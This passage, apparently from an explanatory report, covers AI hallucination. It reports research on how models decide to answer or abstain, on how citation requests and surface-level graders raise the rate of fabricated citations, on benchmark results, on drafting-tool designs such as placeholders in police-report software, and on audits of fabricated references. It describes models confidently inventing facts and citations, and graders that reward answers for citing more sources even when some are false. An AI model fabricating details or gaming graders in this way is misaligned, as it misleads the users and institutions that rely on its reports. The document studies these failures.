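If this explanation is right, a model is more likely to invent details about a subject it half knows than about one it doesn't know at all. It may decline to answer a question about a made-up scholar, but when asked for a real scholar's books, it recognises the name and answers. Deloitte's Australian report fits this pattern because it attributed non-existent works to a real legal academic, though nobody has examined the model Deloitte used.

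*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the warning signs fail to stop an answer. Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible opening token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer (as in "According to") and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal (as in "Unsure"). A positive result means the model leans towards answering, and this lean matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

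Researchers tested ten fairly small open models on three sets of questions. In one set, they had removed a document the model needed to answer, much as a case file might lack a witness statement. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, so they carried information about which questions they could answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

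The researchers traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers build up a push towards answering, and others in later layers counter it, often too weakly to reverse it. A small separate program that read the activity of these components made the decision correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did and cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5. Commercial models are much larger, so these percentages won't apply to them, but the results are evidence against the claim that a model has no information on which to base the decision.

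Naboulsi found a comparable signal for citations. He trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity while the model wrote citations, then tested it on citations from other questions. Given one real and one fabricated citation, the classifier picked out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The result shows that the model's activity differs when it writes a false citation, but not that the model knows, in any ordinary sense, that the citation is false.

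### Forms that demand a detail

Formal documents have set places for particular details. A police report needs a time of arrival, a clinical note has a section for the examination, and a policy claim ends in a footnote. Authors normally fill these places before they publish, so a model's training text will contain few documents that leave them blank. Once a draft reaches "Smith and Jones (", a year is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the paper exists.

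Naboulsi tested this pressure by asking the same models the same questions with and without a request for at least two academic citations. In post-trained models, the request raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. The method he had registered in advance gave a rise from 32% to 57%. He preferred the larger figure because it includes a second check of citations that the software had first accepted as real.

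Longer answers have more room for citations, so a third version of the instructions asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The share was then 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The number of citations explains another part, because models asked for two citations wrote more of them, and an answer counts as fabricated if even one is false. When Naboulsi repeated the analysis with three further models and controlled for the number of citations, the effect shrank considerably but did not disappear. The cause matters little to someone signing a report, who is answerable for every false footnote.

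A fourth version included the instruction that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. The instruction seems easy to add, although some of the citations it removed were presumably real.

A grader who does not check sources can make this worse. Naboulsi built a simple program that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format looked right. The post-trained model's answer scored higher than the base model's 86% of the time, mainly because it had more citations. If a developer's graders judge the same way, they will reward answers for citing more sources, even when some of those sources are false.

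Medical researchers have seen the same effect without any request for citations. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that extracts data from studies, describes models trained on reports of randomised trials. When given a paper that was not a trial, these models supplied the information a trial report would have contained. Other models, without such training, made up numbers of participants. The review covers publications up to 2024, so current models may do this less often. But in more recent tests by Fox and colleagues, the medical scribes that recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls appear to have made the same kind of mistake, by filling the place the note had for an examination.

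Software could put a visible placeholder there instead, and whether drafting tools can do so reliably is a matter for the next section.

### Obscure subjects and confident wording

The argument about one-off facts implies that fabrication should be worse for obscure subjects. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get often-cited facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday, but that three popular chatbots all gave the wrong title for Kalai's dissertation.

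Naboulsi's results complicate this. His questions covered well-known works, obscure works with between 2 and 49 citations, and works that did not exist. Post-training raised fabrication steeply in all three groups, and after he added the three further models, the rise was less steep for obscure works than for famous ones. He had predicted the steepest rise for obscure works, because a model has the least information about them and an unchecked invention would be hardest to notice.

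This result concerns how much fabrication post-training adds, so fabrication could still be more common overall for obscure works. The models are also much smaller than today's leading ones and may not have reliably recalled the details of famous papers either. For now, the expectation that obscure subjects are riskier rests more on theory and individual examples than on direct measurement. A drafter should not assume that a citation is safe because its subject is famous.

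Confident wording is also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three false birthdays in the same plain format it would have used for a correct one. Only repeated questioning revealed the uncertainty, and the reader of a finished report sees just one of the possible drafts. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Readers of a police report or a footnote can mistake that precision for care.

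Post-training may weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Before this stage, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched less well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, attributes such overconfidence partly to training that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers are different from how confident its writing sounds.

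### What developers ask for and what current models do

Developers' published rules favour abstaining over inventing. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and not to convey more confidence than it has. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Without that, nobody can work out whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. Someone drafting a press release would presumably want a different confidence threshold from someone drafting a sworn statement.

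Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the most up-to-date public test of whether models invent an answer instead of leaving a gap. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. A correct answer raises a model's score, a wrong answer lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

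The leading models have improved greatly since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the improvement.

The test also yields a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It measures how often a model invents an answer when it lacks the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest rate at launch was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The lowest in the current version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is 11%.

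A model can know a lot and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the current version of the benchmark, at 68%. If its score of 46 is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly seven in ten of those it didn't get right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and mostly declined the rest. Gemini looks safer for a drafter who cannot check every detail, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

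A low hallucination rate can also mislead, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. An earlier table from Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. A model of that size is unlikely to know much, so it probably achieved that rate by declining nearly every question.

These questions all have answers, whereas a drafting tool will often face a blank that nothing in the file can fill. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a test closer to this situation, combining questions about invented subjects, events after the model's training ended, hard-to-find information, and cases where the relevant context is missing. Good results on ordinary trivia don't guarantee good results on this test, so a model's rank on AA-Omniscience is at best a rough guide to how it would handle a gap in a case file.

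### The cost of declining too often

A model that abstains when evidence is lacking also fails to give some answers it could have got right. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test in which researchers instructed models to abstain in such cases. GPT-4o stopped hallucinating on all 50 items, but it also left unanswered 10% of those it could have answered. The model is old and the test was tiny, so the figure is only an illustration.

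The SimpleQA experiment gives a better idea of the tradeoff. When GPT-5 abstained on inconsistent answers, it lost 7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst ratio of the four models, losing 10 correct answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones. Even at that ratio, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does just over half as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong detail in a police report or a medical record surely does more harm than that.

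However, a model that withholds a fact may leave a patient's allergy out of a document, which can be as dangerous as inventing one. A draft full of gaps also leaves much of the work to the officer or doctor who wanted to save time. If the recording plainly contains most of the missing details, that person may stop taking the gaps seriously or switch to a tool that fills them in.

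## How can a drafting tool be confined to a verified record?

In an invented example, a city publishes a yearly report on repairs to its public housing. The housing department's record for 2025 contains two figures, 412 completed repairs and a repairs budget of £618,000. The report's template also has a field for the completion rate, the share of requested repairs that the city completed. Nobody counted the requests, so nobody can work out that rate.

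Designers can restrict a drafting tool in six main ways, and a product can combine several of them. The table lists them from loosest to strictest, with an example of what each might produce.

| Design | What the draft might contain |
|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the supplied facts | "The city completed 412 repairs, a completion rate of 94%." |
| Retrieval of passages before writing | "The city completed 412 repairs, a completion rate of 91%." (The 91% comes from the previous year's report.) |
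| Approved table of facts | "The city completed 412 repairs at an average cost of £1,500." |
| Placeholders for missing details | "The city completed 412 repairs, a completion rate of [INSERT: completion rate]." |
| Names, figures and quotations copied in by code | "The city completed 412 repairs and spent £618,000." |
| Fixed template with connecting prose | "Repairs completed: 412. Budget: £618,000. Completion rate: not recorded. Despite a limited budget, the service performed well." |

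Across the drafts, the unsupported material shrinks from an invented statistic to a few words of comment. Only the draft with the placeholder contains none, and that lasts only until somebody fills the gap.

### Telling the model to use only the supplied facts

The simplest design puts the record into the prompt with a rule such as "use only the information below". The rule makes unsupported claims less likely, but the model can still write them. For example, a percentage is still a very natural continuation of "a completion rate of", even if the record doesn't contain one.

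Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard that tests this design. It tells each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, using only the text of the article and making no inferences. Vectara's detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate.

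On 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. These figures come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper from another company that makes checking software. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

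Yet Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' test of factual questions. Declining to answer from memory and staying within a supplied text are evidently different skills, so a buyer shouldn't choose a drafting model based only on its results on factual questions.

The pattern was similar when Vectara launched the current version of the leaderboard in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Models that reason at length may add more inferences, which the prompt forbids, but the leaderboard can't show why a model fails.

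These rates are shares of summaries, not of claims, and a summary counts once however many unsupported details it contains. The summaries are also short, at most a fifth of the length of the article. Suppose a report consists of ten such summaries, each with an independent 10% chance of a hallucination. The chance that the report contains at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Vectara also found higher rates for long articles and for technical ones, and a case file is often both.

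The detector makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on Vectara's own work, acknowledges limitations in current detection methods and introduces a second system that judges summaries with the help of examples labelled by people. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, another name for writing from retrieved passages.)

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists grounding scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro fell short on about three in ten of Google's grounding tasks, but on Vectara's leaderboard only 13.6% of its summaries contained a hallucination. Both tests show that leading models often break the instruction to stay within the supplied text, but their tasks and scoring differ, so neither figure predicts how often a city's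 drafting tool would go wrong.

The housing report is harder than an ordinary summary because the template calls for information that isn't in the record. *From Single to Multi*, a study of multi-document summaries, tested this situation by asking models to summarise what documents said about a topic that the documents did not cover. GPT-3.5-turbo still wrote a summary about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o about 44%. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better.

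Vectara's prompt lets a model decline a whole article, but the city needs a model that writes the sentence about the 412 repairs and declines only the sentence about the completion rate.

### Retrieving passages before writing

A real city has thousands of files, so the drafting tool's designers may add retrieval. This helps when the files contain the answer, but when they don't, the search program will normally still return its closest matches. A search for the 2025 completion rate might find the previous year's report, which gives 91%, and the model may present that as the 2025 figure.

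This error is harder to catch than an invented 94%, because a reviewer who follows the citation will find 91% in a real city document. To catch the error, the reviewer must also notice the date.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, from a test that Stanford University researchers ran in 2024. The products and the models behind them have since changed, so the rates are out of date.

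Google's benchmark has more recent results for retrieval in general. With web search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus 73.2%, so even the best of the three failed about one search task in six. On questions they had to answer from memory, the same models scored 76.4%, 55.8% and 30.6%. The two parts use different tasks, so comparing the scores gives only a rough idea of how much search helps.

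Specialist tools can also fabricate citations. Hobbs and Hinson mention a 2025 case in which a federal court sanctioned three lawyers after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.

### Drafting from an approved table of facts

In this design, a person first reads the files and enters each usable fact in a table, with its value, the period it covers and its source. The model receives only this table. It can't copy last year's 91%, because that figure isn't in the table. The table can also include a row for the completion rate marked "not recorded", so the model doesn't have to infer that the figure is missing.

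The model can still combine approved facts into an unapproved one. For example, it may divide a £618,000 budget by 412 repairs and write that the average repair cost £1,500. The inputs and the division are correct, but the budget is what the city planned to spend, and some of the money may have gone unspent or paid for something else.

The best evidence on this design comes from scientific writing. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the known results of 51 recent papers from leading AI conferences and asked them to write each paper again. For each one, the agent received a summary averaging 463 words, the original tables and figures, the bibliography with abstracts, and the program code where available. The researchers told the agents to report the results accurately and produce a complete paper of a set length.

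A language model split each new paper into claims and compared them with the original. An AI agent then rechecked every apparent contradiction. The researchers checked 97 of the major contradictions by hand and agreed with 96% of them. The table gives averages per paper. The presentation score measures how well the new paper covers the key elements of the original. Codex is OpenAI's agent program, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

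| Agent and model | Major contradictions | Presentation (1 to 5) | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 10.2 | 3.26 | 0.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 3.59 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 3.49 | 3.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | 3.86 | 0.2 |
| Claude Code team, Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 3.82 | 0.2 |

Most of the contradictions were in the methods and experiments sections, which need details that a short summary leaves out. Abstracts had almost none. One of the original papers describes a way to animate groups of people, with a formula that penalises characters for overlapping. Claude Code's version added a penalty for standing too far apart. An engineer might well include such a term, so only someone who knew the original would spot the error.

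Miyai and colleagues then repeated the test on 12 papers with summaries about three times as long. Sonnet 4.6's major contradictions fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper, and Sonnet 4's from 8.8 to 5.8. These results suggest that models often invent facts because the record contains too little for the document they have to write, and that adding facts to the record may prevent more of this than adding warnings to the prompt.

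The counts are probably too low for judging institutional documents, because the researchers counted only claims that contradicted the original, not plausible additions that it neither stated nor ruled out. An invented safety briefing, for example, would often go uncounted. On the other hand, the agents had to fill a set number of pages from a few hundred words of summary, whereas a city can publish a short report. A tool without a length target should be less likely to pad.

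### Leaving a placeholder

The simplest way to add placeholders is to instruct the model to insert one whenever a detail is missing. This works only if the model detects that the detail is missing. The small open models that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested often failed to detect missing details, so some would presumably be filled with guesses. Ordinary code can add placeholders more reliably by printing one wherever the table of facts has an empty row, but only for details that somebody thought to list.

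Police forces already use placeholders in Draft One, a product from Axon, which makes Tasers and body-worn cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length from about 200 to 800 words.

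The software then analyses the transcript and suggests details the officer might add by typing or speaking. The model drafts the narrative from the transcript and these additions. In departments that use Axon's records software, it also uses the fields the officer has filled in, and Axon recommends completing all of them first. This advice fits the finding that fuller summaries led to fewer errors.

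Where the audio lacks a necessary detail, the draft may contain an [INSERT] statement describing what is missing. An officer who tries to submit a report with one still in it gets an error message. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, points out that officers can quickly delete these statements. The check therefore ensures only that the statement has been removed. The officer may have left the detail out with nothing to mark the gap, or filled it with a guess, which would add a fabricated fact that the model didn't write.

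Draft One has an optional setting that discourages deletion. A department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. Replacing an [INSERT] statement with new text counts towards the total, whether the new text is a fact or a guess, but removing the statement doesn't.

Axon's audit trail records that an officer added details, but not what the officer typed or said. If a defence lawyer later finds a detail in the report that isn't in the transcript, the system can't show whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. EFF also criticised Axon in 2025 for discarding the drafts. Departments can now keep the original draft, but the setting is off by default, and a stored draft still wouldn't separate the officer's additions from the model's.

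There is little public evidence on how often Draft One's drafts are wrong. The Boulder Police Department in Colorado describes a trial by Axon in which 24 experts scored 120 narratives, some written with Draft One and some without, for comprehensiveness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. The two groups scored the same on the first three measures, and the Draft One narratives scored better on terminology. The experts did not score accuracy, so the trial can't show whether the drafts contained fabricated facts.

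### Copying names, figures and quotations with ordinary code

A model can write "The city completed {repairs_2025} repairs", and an ordinary program can then replace the label with the recorded value, 412. The program copies the value rather than predicting it, so it can't turn 412 into 421. If a label has no value, such as {completion_rate_2025}, the program can stop or print a placeholder. It can also reject any sentence in which the model has written a digit outside a label.

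Quotations work the same way. The model gives the number of a sentence in the record, and the program copies the words. A lawyer whose software copied every quotation from the court's own text couldn't file invented quotations like those in the Louisiana brief. The model could still pick a sentence that misleads out of context.

Scientists have long handled references like this. In the typesetting system that Miyai and colleagues used, an author types a short key and the software prints the full reference from a bibliography file. An invented key matches no entry, so a program can find every one, which is how the researchers counted invented citations. Both versions of Codex produced none. Sonnet 4 produced 3.5 per paper even when given the bibliography, so supplying the sources was not enough without a check on the keys. Deloitte's staff in Australia used generative AI to complete and format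 citations, a job reference software can do without inventing anything. A reference copied by such software is real but may not support the sentence that cites it.

Draft One automatically copies the date and time of the recording and the name and rank of the officer who made it. Axon still tells officers to double-check the name and date. If the system lists a camera under the wrong officer, the program will copy the wrong name every time. The time of a recording may also differ from the time of the event.

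Errors can still enter through the words around a copied value. In the housing report, the program correctly inserts £618,000, but the model has written "spent" in front of it. The model could also write that the city repaired 412 homes, although one home may have needed five repairs. Or it could claim that the city completed "nearly all" requests, which asserts a completion rate but wouldn't be caught by a ban on digits.

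### Writing only between fixed sentences

In the strictest design, the model doesn't write those surrounding words either. The city approves sentences in advance, such as "The repairs budget for {year} was {budget}", and code fills in the values. The model writes only the prose that connects these sentences.

Connecting prose can still introduce claims. "Despite a limited budget" adds the claim that the budget was limited, though the record contains nothing to compare the budget with. "As a result" adds a claim about cause. A designer can restrict the model to a list of neutral phrases, but the model then contributes so little that a mail merge could replace it.

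A template can also pressure people to invent facts. If the software won't release the report until the completion rate has a number, someone will be tempted to make one up, with or without AI. Accepting "not recorded" as a valid entry is probably the easiest protection to add in any of these designs. Readers also learn from that entry that the city doesn't count requests for repairs.

### When the record itself is wrong

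All six designs keep a draft close to its record, so none of them helps when the record is wrong. The Utah draft in which an officer turned into a frog came from Draft One, which the Heber City police were trying out in December 2025. In FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer*, Sergeant Rick Keel said the software had picked up the soundtrack of the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*. Departments can have Draft One plant absurd sentences to test whether officers read their drafts, but Keel attributed this one to the film.

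In one sense the model followed its record, because the dialogue was on the recording. But it treated lines from a film as statements about the officer, which a person would not have done. The police have not published the transcript, so it's unclear whether the transcription or the drafting step went wrong. A stricter instruction to use only the transcript would have made no difference, because the detail about the frog came from the transcript.

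The frog error was harmless because nobody could believe it. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have reported that someone in the room had threatened to use a knife. An officer would be much more likely to overlook that claim, and a prosecutor would have no reason to doubt it.

Checking against the transcript wouldn't expose the mistake either. A reviewer would have to play the recording, which Axon's default settings can prevent. When a department creates a new role in the system, people in that role can read transcripts and request drafts but can't play the footage unless an administrator allows it.

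Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026) reports that Heber City also tried Code Four, a rival product that uses both audio and video. Footage of a television could in principle show where the voices came from, but a product that interprets images can also misread them.

An audio record has gaps as well as errors. Draft One can't include anything that nobody said aloud, so Axon advises officers to narrate what they see, repeat what people say to them, and translate aloud when someone speaks another language. This makes the transcript fuller, but more of it is then the officer's own account. If an officer mistranslates a witness, the draft will present the mistranslation as the witness's statement.

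The Boulder police say drafts can be worse for chaotic incidents, scenes where several people talk at once, long interviews and serious crimes. Axon disables Draft One by default for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest, though departments can switch it back on. Errors in these reports are likely to do the most damage, so the default seems sensible.

### What the strict designs cost

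Draft One's appeal is speed. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Heber City police chief Parker Sever says a report that once took an hour now takes about ten minutes, and that the AI's reports are better than those his officers used to write. This is one chief's estimate, and EFF notes that some other agencies found no real time savings. If officers had to check the recording and enter every fact in a table before the model wrote anything, much of the time saved would be lost.

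Strict designs don't necessarily produce worse documents, however. In the reconstruction study, giving Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 the longer summaries raised its presentation score from 3.83 to 4.17 and cut its errors by three quarters. Presentation and accuracy improved together, although a comparison between systems had suggested a tradeoff, with Sonnet 4.6 scoring higher for presentation than Codex with GPT-5.4 but making more than three times as many major errors. Another model prepared the summaries from the finished paper. A city has no finished report to summarise, so a person would have to do most of that work.

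Building a verified record is worth the effort when the same document is written repeatedly. The housing report needs the same few rows every year, so the city can build the table once and update it with little work. A policy paper has new facts and a new argument each time, so listing every fact in advance may take nearly as long as writing the paper. Police reports are somewhere in between, because names, dates and addresses fit into fields but the account of what happened doesn't.

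A strict design can also leave out important facts. Suppose the housing file contains an email from a contractor who stopped accepting repair requests in November. The table has no row for it, so the report gives the 412 repairs without mentioning that tenants couldn't request any for two months. A model with access to the whole file might have included the email. This omission could mislead the council more than a wrong completion rate, and checking the draft against the table wouldn't reveal it.

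It therefore makes sense to choose the design sentence by sentence. Code can copy figures, names, dates, quotations and references exactly, which matters because a small error in these does harm. Judgments and explanations need someone who knows the case. For the housing report, the city could have code insert the 412 repairs and the £618,000 and print "not recorded" for the completion rate, while a housing officer writes the paragraph about November.

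## What does a citation prove?

Reference software can copy a bibliography entry without error, but a correct entry shows only that the source exists. Readers of a footnote usually also assume that the source supports the sentence and that the author or model used the source when writing it.

The invented care-home review cites a lighting study for its claim that brighter corridors halve the number of falls. The study exists, so the citation passes a check for made-up sources, but the study covers only electricity costs and doesn't support the claim. The model may not have used the study either. It may have written the sentence from what it learned in training, then cited the study because nothing else in the file mentioned lighting.

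### Looking up a reference

A reference checker looks up each reference in bibliographic databases, such as PubMed for medicine or OpenAlex for research in general. It first splits the reference into title, authors, year, journal and any identifier, a code that belongs to a single publication. If there is an identifier, the checker can retrieve the matching record and compare its details with those in the reference. Otherwise it searches for the title and accepts a record whose title is similar enough, because authors abbreviate titles and make typing mistakes.

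Checkers raise false alarms about real works that the databases don't cover, such as papers in small or non-English journals, and about references so garbled that the title no longer matches. They also miss some fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with the title and venue of a real paper but an entirely wrong list of authors. The people named are all prominent in the field, so the reference looks natural, and a checker that compares only titles would accept it.

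A checker can leave a lot of manual work. In the same audit, the researchers began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may be false too.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues took their references from four large collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and they used a 10% sample of the recent ones. They checked the references in four steps.

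1. Software searched for each title in a combined index of two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found a match for 95.1% of references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the rest and removed those that didn't appear to be academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, since the software had misread some, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
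4. They looked up what remained in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

The first step alone would flag about five in every hundred references, most of them real. The second step works better for scientific papers than for government policy papers, which cite many official reports and news articles that these databases mostly don't cover.

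Some real references remained unmatched even after the fourth step, so Zhao and colleagues measured the unmatched share before language models came into wide use and counted only the rise above that level as fabricated. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were fabricated. This method gives a rate for a whole collection but can't show which references are fabricated.

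| Collection | References checked | Estimated share non-existent, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers evidently scaled the last number up from their sample to all of PubMed Central. SSRN has by far the highest rate, and its papers on law and social science are probably the closest of the four to policy writing. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 non-existent references. The data stop in August, so this total assumes that the trend continued for the last four months.

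To test the estimate, Zhao and colleagues inspected many unmatched references by hand to see why matching had failed. They also repeated the calculation with different settings and got similar results. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. They then used the wording of abstracts to estimate language model use in each arXiv subfield, and subfields with more use had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44). Language models therefore look like the main cause, although any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match would also inflate the estimate.

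The estimate is probably too low in other respects. It counts only invented titles, so it misses real titles with false authors, which the researchers believe are much rarer. A false reference that several papers have copied could also pass the Google Scholar step.

The false references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An editor who looks for obviously fake papers will therefore miss most of the affected ones.

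Existing checks stopped few non-existent references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the false references were still there. Even specialists in language technology publish them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three of that field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025.

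### The Columbia audit of biomedical papers

Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published another large audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They scanned about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

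According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their system retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared that record with what the citing paper claimed. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched four databases for the references that still didn't match. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

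The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated are probably real. The team didn't estimate how many fabrications the system missed, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Review articles, which doctors use to write clinical guidelines, had a 57% higher rate than other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

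The two audits differ widely on how common fabricated references are. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 non-existent references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what the Columbia team found in more than three years. Much of the gap is probably because the Columbia team checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier and left out about 28 million that didn't. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only with an identifier that was invented or belonged to another work, and most fabrications probably have no identifier at all.

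The Columbia count is best treated as a minimum. The other estimate may be somewhat high or low, but both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the trend is well established.

### Measuring whether sources support the sentences

Researchers usually measure how well citations support a text with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, counting only statements that need a citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the care-home review makes five statements that need a citation.

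| Statement | Citations | What the cited sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| The home recorded fourteen falls. | 1 | The incident log lists all fourteen. |
| Nine falls happened with one carer on duty. | 2 | The log confirms this, but the lighting study doesn't mention it. |
| Brighter corridors halve the number of falls. | 1 | The lighting study measured only electricity costs. |
| The home replaced its handrails in May. | 0 | |
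| The manager knew about the falls and asked for more staff. | 2 | The log shows that she knew, and her interview shows that she asked. |

The citations fully support the first, second and last statements, so citation recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support at least part of their statement, so citation precision is about 67%. The statement about handrails lowers recall but not precision. An author could raise precision by deleting every doubtful citation, but readers could then check fewer claims.

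Definitions of the two measures vary in detail. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells LLM judges to give a recall score of zero, as here, to a claim that needs a citation but has none. It also tells them to accept a citation as relevant even if it supports only some key points. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the two measures to a 2023 test called ALCE. Also in 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang published an early audit of AI search engines, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

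*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined how often cited pages support the statements in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results. The researchers entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and used a program to compare each cited statement with the pages it cited. The program classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check as supported. It was stricter than the people who checked a sample of 100, so the researchers corrected the figure to 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%.

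One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited contained that advice.

The 56.7% covers only statements with a citation. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If these count as failures, as they do in citation recall, the share of scorable factual statements supported by the cited pages falls to about 40%.

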